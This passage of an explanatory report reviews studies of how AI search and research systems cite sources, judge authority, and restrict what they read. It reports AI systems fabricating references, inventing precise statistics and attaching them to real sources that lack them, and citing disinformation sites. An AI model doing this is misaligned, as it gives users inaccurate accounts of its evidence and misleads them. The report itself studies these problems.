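| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time at every setting, so the models were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. A model with many pages in its context is more likely to mix up facts from different pages or cite the wrong page for a fact.

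Other explanations are possible. A model that has made only two searches has little to write about, and a short, general report is easier to support than a long one full of dates and figures. The study did not control for the number or difficulty of the claims.

They also don't give the number of citations behind each percentage. Every figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could come from a sample of fewer than 50 citations, and in a sample that small, chance could explain much of its decline. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4's decline, which is large, although the individual changes between 10 and 100 calls are small.

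A report with a lower share of supported claims can still contain more of them. In a hypothetical case, a short report with 10 claims, 80% of them supported, has 8 supported claims, while a long report with 100 claims, 40% of them supported, has 40. The long report might be the better starting point for a user who plans to delete the unsupported claims, if the checker can reliably identify them.

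### Where mistakes enter a report

Many research agents are teams of smaller agents, each running a language model. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through three such open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit.

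The tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that lacks support. A language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator had received when it wrote the report. If the orchestrator introduced the mistake, the search ends there. Otherwise the procedure finds the passage that the sentence came from, moves back to the agent that wrote that passage, and repeats the comparison until it finds the mistake or reaches a source document. It distinguishes four kinds of mistake:

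- Hallucination: the agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the inputs support the sentence, but only in a passage that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the inputs had a citation, and the agent left it out.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

Suppose a researcher's notes cite the police report for the 18% fall in injuries in Marrowick. The orchestrator produces uncited output if it repeats the figure without the citation. If it adds that drivers slowed down, which nothing in the notes supports, that claim is a hallucination.

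Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research questions. All three had low citation recall, but for different reasons.

| System | Citation recall | Agents that introduced the mistakes | Mistakes that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, chapter writer 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

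Most of the unsupported sentences from AI-Q and MS-Agent agreed with what the agent had read but had faulty citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a web page. Readers can't open those notes, so a filter would delete the sentences, although someone with the system's logs might be able to restore the proper links. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, by contrast, repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to real sources that did not contain them. The researchers think the most likely reason for this difference is that TrajectoryKit runs entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

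The team also sampled sentences from every agent, including sentences that never reached the final report. Agents that summarized one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. AI-Q's searcher also wrote summaries that combined all the pages found by a query, and 62.0% of the sentences in those summaries contained a mistake, as did 70.8% of the sentences from AI-Q's researcher. Weaker models don't fully explain this pattern, because MS-Agent's searcher had the 0.9% rate while using GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. Merging several documents seems to be harder, which fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues saw as their models searched more.

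Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original excerpts from web pages. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction, and the reports' overall quality stayed about the same. The gains in recall are uncertain because each recall figure had a standard error of three to four percentage points.

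The tracing method's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the breakdown by type of mistake is approximate. TrajectoryKit still clearly differs from the other two systems.

### Invented references

Error rates are highest in tests where models have to supply references themselves. *GhostCite* tested 13 models by asking for citations in various fields and found that 14% to 95% of the references were invented, depending on the model. Another 2026 study, *CiteAudit*, found a range of 11% to 57% for commercially deployed models, according to Onweller and colleagues. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of published papers, cites earlier estimates of 30% to 69% for biomedical references.

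Such rates depend heavily on whether the model can search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* studied references on intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions. It used a single prompt and no retrieval, so it lists this dependence among its limitations.

Rates of invented references can be much lower for systems that collect papers before they write. *BizSage* (2026) compared its own research agent for business studies with several other systems, checking every reference in 20 literature surveys from each. The references were looked up in CrossRef, a database of scholarly publications, and people reviewed those it did not match. The paper reports no invented references among the 894 from its own agent, five from a competitor, InternAgent-1.5, and two from another, EvoScientist. The remaining systems gave no references.

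The developers were testing their own product, so an independent audit would carry more weight. Their less flattering result for InternAgent-1.5 was that about 40% of its genuine references came from unrelated fields. This result is more useful for removing bad sources, because checking only that a document exists would keep all of those references.

Invented references have also reached the published literature. *GhostCite* examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences and journals. It found invalid citations in 1.07% of the papers, with an increase of 80.9% in 2025. *Fabricated citations*, which covers 2.5 million biomedical papers, also reports an accelerating rate. Reviewers often miss such errors. *GhostCite* also surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of those who review papers said they did not check references thoroughly. A program that accepts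 a work as real because another paper cites it could therefore approve an invented one.

### Comparing the audits

The table shows what each audit counted and who judged it. Some results are shares of good citations and others are shares of errors.

| Audit | Systems and date | Unit counted | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Eight AI search tools, February 2025 | Answer identifying a news article | People | More than 60% incorrect |
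| SourceCheckup | Several language models, published 2025 | Whole medical response | Language model | 50–90% without full support |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Nine search and research tools, August 2025 | Citation | GPT-5 | 31–79% accurate |
| EBU | Four chatbots, published October 2025 | Whole answer about the news | Journalists | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Small claim | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% unsupported |
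| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven leading models with web search, published May 2026 | Citation paired with a claim | Language model | 39–77% supported |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research systems, 2026 | Sentence that needs a citation | GPT-5 mini | 7–59% supported |
| *GhostCite* | 13 language models, published 2026 | Reference supplied by a model | Verification software | 14–95% invented |

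An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, even if they all counted errors, because it would combine whole answers with small claims, and invented documents with real ones that lack a detail. Weighting by sample size would not help, because the 98,020 claims from AI Overviews would dominate the result, and half of the searches behind that study were about sports.

The figures also can't show whether citations are getting better or worse. GPT-5 Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 79% in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the PwC test published in May 2026, but the first was a finished OpenAI product and the second was a model inside PwC's own agent. The two audits also used different questions and judging rules. The 11% for AI Overviews is weak evidence of progress since SourceCheckup, because a brief summary of a trending topic is an easier task than a medical answer,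 and the check accepted support from any page the Overview cited.

Measuring a trend requires asking successive versions of a product the same questions and using the same judge. The PwC comparison comes closest to this, and it shows no steady improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. The newer models may have searched more or written more detailed claims, and the scores don't separate these effects from a real change in accuracy.

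None of the audits in the table tested models released since the summer of 2026. Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but they measured whether a report's main conclusions overstate its evidence. A report can do well on that measure and still contain many sentences with missing or incorrect citations.

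## How a source is judged authoritative

Whether a source is authoritative is separate from whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In the Marrowick answer, the anonymous blog supports sentence E but isn't authoritative, while the police report cited for sentence B is authoritative but doesn't support the whole sentence.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often cited pages support the claim and are a suitable kind of source. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair, to ten models with web search, then compared 761,495 citations with the pages they point to. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not contain the claim or had only loosely related material. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for its subject.

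The published shares imply that about 7% of citations both failed the support test and came from an unsuitable source, slightly fewer than if the two problems were unrelated. About three in ten of the citations that passed the support test came from an unsuitable source. A filter that required both support and authority would reject about half of all citations. It would reject more with a stricter support test, because Seo and colleagues did not count exaggerated claims, or claims that contradict their source, as failures.

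Testing support means comparing two texts. Testing authority requires a standard, which somebody has to write down.

### Lists and scores for whole websites

The simplest standard is a list of approved sites. A program reads the address of each cited page and keeps the citation if the site is on the list. The user, an employer or the company behind the assistant can draw up the list, and anyone who sees it can predict what the program will accept. The next section covers whether an AI system obeys such a list while searching.

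Domain credibility scores grade a website instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets and other publishers, covers about 8,000 domains. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used its ratings to grade the sources that four assistants chose. They added some categories of their own, counting government websites and research publications as credible.

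The researchers selected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They asked each assistant about every claim several times, sometimes posing as a fact-checker and sometimes as a person who believed the claim.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
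|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Most of the remaining sources had intermediate ratings. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, which helps explain the large gap in the last column. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources were non-credible. The four assistants together cited disinformation sites about 130 times on that topic, and roughly three-quarters of those sites had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's attitude made little difference, though GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user believed the claim.

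These percentages exclude unrated sites, which matters most for local claims. In GPT-5's answers on local matters, cited sources supported 82.7% of the factual statements, but credible sources supported only 63.9%. The two averages may not cover exactly the same answers, so the gap is approximate. A filter that treated unrated sites as unreliable would still delete a good deal of supported local information.

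A rating for a whole site also can't separate its good pages from its weak ones. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and examined the 615 sources it cited. About 76% came from established institutions such as the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, but 64.7% of all the pages named no author, 60.8% listed no references, and 40.7% were dated before 2020 or had no visible date. Among pages from medical institutions, only 13.3% listed references. Many of these pages may be accurate, but a reader can't learn from the site's name how anyone checked them.

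Lists of approved sites can also exclude reliable specialist blogs. For example, a cardiologist may write a careful, fully referenced article on a personal site that no rating service has examined.

### Scores for individual pages

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, grade each page separately. A language model reads the page and its metadata and gives it from 1 to 5 points on eight measures:

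- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy, including whether the page cites evidence
- neutrality of tone
- freshness
- accountability of the author
- openness about who owns the site
- authority of the domain
- clarity of the layout, with penalties for intrusive advertising

The researchers wrote the rubric, drawing partly on Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results. The cardiologist's article could earn 5 for its author, although an unknown site gets only 3 for domain authority. Government and university sites automatically get 5 for domain authority, but a poor page on one can lose points on the other measures.

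The overall score gives the first three measures one and a half times the weight of the others and converts the result to a scale of 100. Averaging can hide a fatal fault. A page with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score

(1.5 × (5 + 1 + 5) + 5 × 5) / 47.5 = 87.4%.

A filter based on SourceBench would need a separate minimum for accuracy, because 87.4 is higher than the average score of all but one system Jin and colleagues tested.

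Researchers collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems answering 100 questions. GPT-5's sources scored highest, averaging 89.1, followed by those from Grok 4.1 Fast at 83.4 and the search tool Gensee at 81.8. The other nine systems scored between 78.3 and 81.5. GPT-5 led on accuracy and domain authority, but its sources were slightly less relevant than the top results of an ordinary Google search.

The small differences among the lower-ranked systems are weak evidence of which is better. Two graduate students graded 45 pages to calibrate the model, and its marks differed from theirs by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average, depending on the measure. The examples in the model's instructions came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, which makes the tool that came third.

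### Scores for types of source, by subject

Seo and colleagues score each type of source separately for each subject, because a programmers' forum may be the best place to find out why code fails but a poor place to look up a drug dose. The table gives seven of their ten subjects. A score of 1 or 2 makes a source unsuitable for that subject.

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
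|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers set the scores themselves, then asked 100 specialists, ten for each subject, to rate the same combinations. No score differed from the specialists' consensus by two points or more.

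By this standard, 38.3% of citations to pages on medicine, law and finance were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% on other subjects. Part of that gap exists because the table is stricter on those three subjects. Models also differed widely, and those with the most suitable sources did not always represent them accurately. For GPT-5, 8.0% of sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of citations failed the support test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.1% were unsuitable and 12.3% failed the support test.

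Models from the same company chose similar kinds of source. The company accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the sources were, which suggests that a company's search system matters more than the model. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

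GPT-5 did best on suitability here and came first in SourceBench, but it had the lowest share of credible sources in Vykopal and colleagues' test. The tests used different questions and standards, and Vykopal and colleagues used the ChatGPT website instead of the developer interface. The website switched GPT-5 into a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The website controlled the switching, so the extra reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

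Scoring sources with a type table also produces errors. The cardiologist's article gets a 1, the same as an anonymous post about miracle cures. So does a Wikipedia article on a disease, although Jacques and colleagues count Wikipedia as an established source and found references on every encyclopedia page in their sample. The table also uses the subject of the page rather than that of the question, so a lifestyle blog that the model classifies as "everyday life" scores 4 even when a medical answer cites it.

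The reported rates are uncertain too. The model that classified the pages agreed with human labels for source type 83% of the time. The researchers couldn't retrieve 42% of the addresses. Retrieval failed most often for forum pages, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than reported.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper, one its journal has withdrawn, can pass all these tests because it still has named authors, references and a respected journal's name. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that a reader may also find an archived copy from before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper.

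Language models have a poor record of noticing when a paper has been retracted or is otherwise doubtful. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 such papers without mentioning the problem. In another study, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Those chatbots are now old. A filter can check for retractions in public databases such as Retraction Watch instead of relying on a model's memory.

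*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score based on such databases:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them retracted, would score 0.95. An answer can therefore score high despite a serious error, and a user who wants to correct it needs the name of the retracted paper more than the score. The formula doesn't penalize an answer that mentions a retracted paper to explain its retraction.

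### Many pages, one origin

A user may ask for two or three sources per claim as a safeguard. This helps only if the sources are independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use simulated reports that are each correct 65% of the time. If a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false, three independent reports in its favour raise the probability that it is true to

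0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 0.865.

If two of the reports merely copy the third, the probability stays at 0.65.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models treat copies of a news report as confirmation that it is true. Two of the models answered that they were unsure after seeing a single report, but answered that it was true after seeing copies of it. Software that looks for similar wording can't be relied on to remove the copies, because in this test it never detected an article that a language model had rewritten. Better signs of copying include a news agency's credit, common ownership of two outlets, publication within hours of the original, and shared errors.

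The same problem affects peer-reviewed research, since several papers may report one clinical trial. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models give such papers too much combined weight even when they can recognize the connection. A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once, but Shao and colleagues found that how much this helps depends on how the model weighs the reports without that instruction.

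Repetition can override a model's preference for more credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each version to a different source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the original preferences.

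### Letting the model decide

A user who asks only for "good" sources leaves the judgement to the model, which may respond to how authoritative a text looks. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied the same weakness with statistics. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, either gave only a figure or also described a sound method. The description came with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In one impossible version, a sample of 2,400 customers produced a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is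 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

An influence of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources gave a retention rate of about 82%, while the analyst gave 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still settled on 52–55%, an influence of between 0.82 and 0.91.

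When the models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, they identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. They did worse on subtler errors, and none identified the impossible advertising statistic more than 23% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim they reviewed, so reviewing each source separately would raise many false alarms.

When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The totals for Claude Opus 4.5 were almost identical, at 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. The gap was somewhat wider for GPT-5.4, at 0.48 and 0.58.

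Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. The influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 fell to 0.28, but the influence of valid ones also fell, to 0.50. The researchers call this blanket scepticism. The description fits GPT-5.4 less well, since its figures fell to 0.26 for impossible statistics and 0.54 for valid ones. With Qwen 32B, the checklist made impossible statistics more influential.

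### Ranking sources by reliability

A system can also apply a standard of authority before the model writes, by changing the order of the search results. Ordinary retrieval ranks documents by how closely their content matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity by a reliability prior, a number assigned in advance to each type of source:

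score = similarity × reliability prior

Their priors include 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Suppose that a user asks whether two drugs are safe together and the search finds two documents, with invented similarities:

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post on this exact combination | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
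| Peer-reviewed article on one of the drugs | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The combined score ranks the article first, whereas similarity alone would rank the blog post first. If the article's similarity were 0.40, its score would be 0.38 and the blog post would rank first. Unlike a list of approved sites, this method can admit a blog that matches the question much better than anything else.

The researchers tested the method on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two questions. The test was small, and its misleading documents had accurate labels such as "AI-generated". Anyone who could label a misleading document "peer-reviewed" would give that document the highest prior.

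### Who should set the standard

The case for letting specialists set the standard is that most users can't judge sources in every field. Jacques and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of American adults lack proficient health literacy. Specialists also agreed closely when they rated Seo and colleagues' table. And users can't adjust a shared standard, as they could a personal one, to admit only sources they agree with. Seo and colleagues suggest asking 20 to 50 experts per subject and publishing how far their ratings differ.

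A central list is limited because its makers can rate only the sources they know. For example, it may omit a newspaper in a minority language because none of its compilers could read it. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings they used may reflect regional or cultural biases. Seo and colleagues, who studied only English-language questions, warn that their categories may not suit countries with prominent state-affiliated media, or those where people share knowledge on one large platform, such as Zhihu in China.

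New findings have a similar problem, because Seo and colleagues' instructions don't count preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, as research. A new result can't earn the top score as research until a journal or conference publishes it, which may take months. Local knowledge may never appear in a journal or a national newspaper. If the only public record of Marrowick's 140 new signs is a resident's blog, any list of authoritative sites will exclude a true statement that nobody has reason to doubt.

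Letting users set the standard avoids some of these exclusions, because a historian of Marrowick can admit the blog and a doctor can insist on clinical guidelines. But users must then know which sources are good, which is often what they wanted the assistant to work out. A system could reduce the harm from either approach by treating "unrated" and "unreliable" sources differently. It could delete claims that rest on sites somebody has found unreliable, and keep sentence E with a note that nobody has rated its source.

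## Limiting the sources a system may use before it writes

Users can apply their own standard for sources before the system writes by limiting what it reads. The controls range from a sentence in the prompt to a fixed set of documents with no web access. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | Asks the model to list its sources or choose good ones | Every site, and model memory |
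| Preference for named sites | Gives those sites more weight | Every other site, and model memory |
| Filter on search results | Keeps pages from other sites away from the model | Weak pages on permitted sites, and model memory |
| Closed document set | Gives the model only documents that somebody has chosen | Errors in those documents, and model memory |

Model memory appears in every row because these controls affect only what the model reads, not what it learned in training.

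### Requests in the prompt

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest request, which is to add the words "List your Sources." to a question. In June and July 2026, the researchers put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. They asked each product every question five times as written and five times with the added words, which produced 600 answers. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

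| Product | Question only | With "List your Sources." |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| Google AI Overviews | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 10.3 |

Only ChatGPT's average changed much, and the increase may be due to chance. A few ChatGPT answers had extremely long lists of sources, while its median was close to those of the other products, at 10 to 12. ChatGPT's overall average ranges from 24.1 to 38.9 depending on which annotator's collected answers are left out.

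The request barely changed the kinds of source the answers cited. Government sites gained 2.1 percentage points and commercial health sites 1.6, and no other category changed by more than 1.6 points. The subject of the question made a much larger difference. Academic sources accounted for 56.9% of citations in answers about whether a treatment works, compared with 21.6% across all the English answers. Answers about medication relied most on commercial health sites.

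The result shows that a user can't improve the sources merely by asking to see them with "List your Sources." A request that specifies which sources to use, such as clinical guidelines only, might still work.

### A preference for trusted sites

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific instruction in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, a study of Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU. Its prompt for web searches told the model to prefer authoritative sources, listed trusted sites, and warned against blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

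In April 2026 the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer 287 questions twice, once with this prompt and once without its section on choosing sources. They counted how many citations pointed to a site on the list.

| | Completed answers | Citations | Citations to listed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the list | 275 | 1,183 | 21% |
| Without the list | 274 | 1,330 | 12% |

The instruction nearly doubled the share of citations to trusted sites, but about four in five citations still went to other sites, and a user who wanted only trusted sites would have had to reject them. The prompt only asked the model to prefer the listed sites, so these citations did not break a rule. Many of them may have been to good sources, but experts did not review the answers from this test.

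Small technical differences seem to have affected the choice of sources more than the list did. In the 287 answers that the service produced by web search, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the April test, which used the same model, questions and search tool, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The test differed from the service's own run in two ways: it required citations in a fixed format, and the two took place a few days apart. Einarsson and colleagues can't separate these two causes and conclude that a measurement from one configuration may not hold for another. An instruction that works well in a chatbot's app may therefore work differently through its developer interface.

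Some products build a preference for certain sources into the search instead of leaving it to the prompt. Since February 2026, ChatGPT's research agent, deep research, has let users list the websites they want it to use. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can switch on "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search", which gives the listed sites more weight but still searches the rest of the web. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more weight.

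### Filters on search results

If the user leaves that option off, deep research searches only the named sites. The list covers only websites, so deep research can also use uploaded files and connected apps such as Google Drive, and eligible apps are available automatically. Someone who wants a report from the named sites alone should also check which files and apps it can use. The user can also interrupt the research to change which sources it may use.

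OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer similar filters to developers who build their own products. The table shows the options in their documentation from the second half of 2026.

| Search tool | List of permitted sites | List of blocked sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Up to 100 | Up to 100 |
| Anthropic web search | Yes | Yes, but not in the same request |
| Google Search with Gemini | No | Yes |

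OpenAI's and Anthropic's domain filters automatically include subdomains, so a developer who permits a university's website also admits any student blogs hosted on its subdomains. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, developers can limit a search to one section of a site, but the separate tool for fetching whole pages can filter only by complete domain. An entry that blocks a newspaper's opinion section would therefore work in the search tool but have no effect in the fetching tool.

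Google's filter only lets developers block particular domains, and Google's *EnterpriseWebSearch* sets a default limit of 2,000 blocked domains for its business search tool. A block list can keep out known bad sites, but it can't enforce a standard such as "official sources only", because any unlisted site stays available. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a false claim on a personal page and found AI assistants repeating it within a day. No block list would have included that page in advance. Developers who need a list of permitted sites can instead connect Gemini to an outside search company such as Exa, as described in Google's *Grounding with Exa web search*.

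Filters can also fail. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or about 6%. This is one person's report, and it covers pages that the model consulted but may not have cited. Developers can catch such failures by checking the source addresses for each answer against the list of blocked domains.

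A filter has no effect if the model doesn't search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that Claude answers without searching when a question draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts or basic science. OpenAI's newer interface has domain filters but also lets the model decide whether to search. Its older interface always searches but has no domain filters. Gemini also decides whether to search, according to Parallel, a search company that works with Google's platform.

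Suppose a developer permits only German government sites and a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from memory and cite nothing, even though the filter is working. Because the developer interfaces record each search, software can detect that no search took place and either reject the answer or ask the model to try again with a search.

### A closed set of documents

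The strictest control is to exclude the open web. A company might load its manuals, or a hospital its clinical guidelines, into a searchable collection (a "data store" in Google's *Grounding API*) and have the model answer only from those documents. Uploading a file to ChatGPT isn't enough to limit deep research to that file, because deep research also searches the public web by default.

The set of sources has to contain the answer, but it may not need to exclude irrelevant material. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested this with short facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the country a university is in. Each prompt contained about 50 facts, including those Canedo had identified as leading to the answer. Canedo replaced the other facts with facts about an unrelated subject and scored the answers by F1, here a measure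 from 0 to 1 of how closely their wording matches the correct answer. Across 125 questions and four models, the score was 0.579 before the replacement and 0.583 after.

The result suggests that someone building a closed set should worry more about leaving out a useful document than about including an irrelevant one. But it is a limited guide, because on average almost half of the facts in each prompt were still relevant after the replacement, and no search program had to find them. In a large collection, irrelevant documents could also make the search less accurate.

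### What the model adds from memory

A model with the right documents in front of it can still add things that they don't contain. To measure how much, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked an open question: "With this information, tell me about [Topic]." They split each answer into single facts and used an entailment model to decide which ones followed from the supplied text. Their score is

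contextual knowledge = 100 × (facts in the answer that follow from the text) / (all facts in the answer).

If an answer contains 20 facts and 14 of them follow from the supplied text, it scores 70. In English, most models levelled off between 70 and 75 as the researchers supplied more text. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55. So at least a quarter of the facts in a typical answer came from outside the text, and nearly half did for the two reasoning models.

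These figures probably overstate the leakage a careful user would see. Tao and colleagues invited the model to use the text but didn't forbid it to add anything else. They also counted every fact that doesn't follow from the text as memory, including new inferences. The annotators in *CiteEval* traced far fewer statements to memory in answers written from retrieved documents. All the models Tao and colleagues tested are now old.

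Material from outside the supplied text became more common towards the end of an answer. When the model was given only 10 or 20 sentences, the share of outside material was high throughout. A strict filter that leaves the model with little text could therefore increase the share of the answer that comes from memory, unless the prompt also forbids outside material. Tao and colleagues found that telling the model to use only the supplied text, and to draw evenly on all parts of it, raised the share of the answer that followed from that text.

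Canedo tested how strictly models follow such an instruction. One prompt told six models to answer "using only the provided facts" and to quote the facts they used. Another let them add their own knowledge. The models received the correct facts, facts for a different question, or a note that no facts were available. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Facts supplied | Only the provided facts | Own knowledge allowed |
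|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When the models were given no facts, the strict instruction reduced the score by nearly 90%, from 0.299 to 0.035, and a reworded version reduced it to 0.019. The models could evidently answer many of the questions without the facts, but didn't when told to use only the facts provided. Scores in the second row were almost zero under the strict prompt for the same reason. When the models could use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 in that row on questions they had been able to answer without any facts, and 0.006 on the rest.

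Canedo cautions that the drop from 0.299 to 0.035 comes from an experiment with nothing to read, not from a working system whose search finds evidence. The closest practical case is a filter so narrow that the search returns no results. Besides banning outside knowledge, the strict prompt was the only one that required a fixed format with evidence. The paper also describes the prompt behind the 0.299 figure in two different ways.

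In the first row, the strict instruction appears to lower the score by about 0.05 when the documents contain the answer. Canedo considers that comparison invalid because the scoring program handles the two answer formats differently, and changing one of its settings reversed which prompt scored higher. An earlier version of the experiment had a similar problem. It compared the strict prompt with facts against a freer prompt without them, and seemed to show that supplying facts made answers to harder questions worse, a finding Canedo has retracted.

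Whether a model follows its instructions also depends on when it sees the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a one-sentence document that contradicted what they had learned, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. When told to answer only from the document, the models repeated the false statement nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still repeated it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

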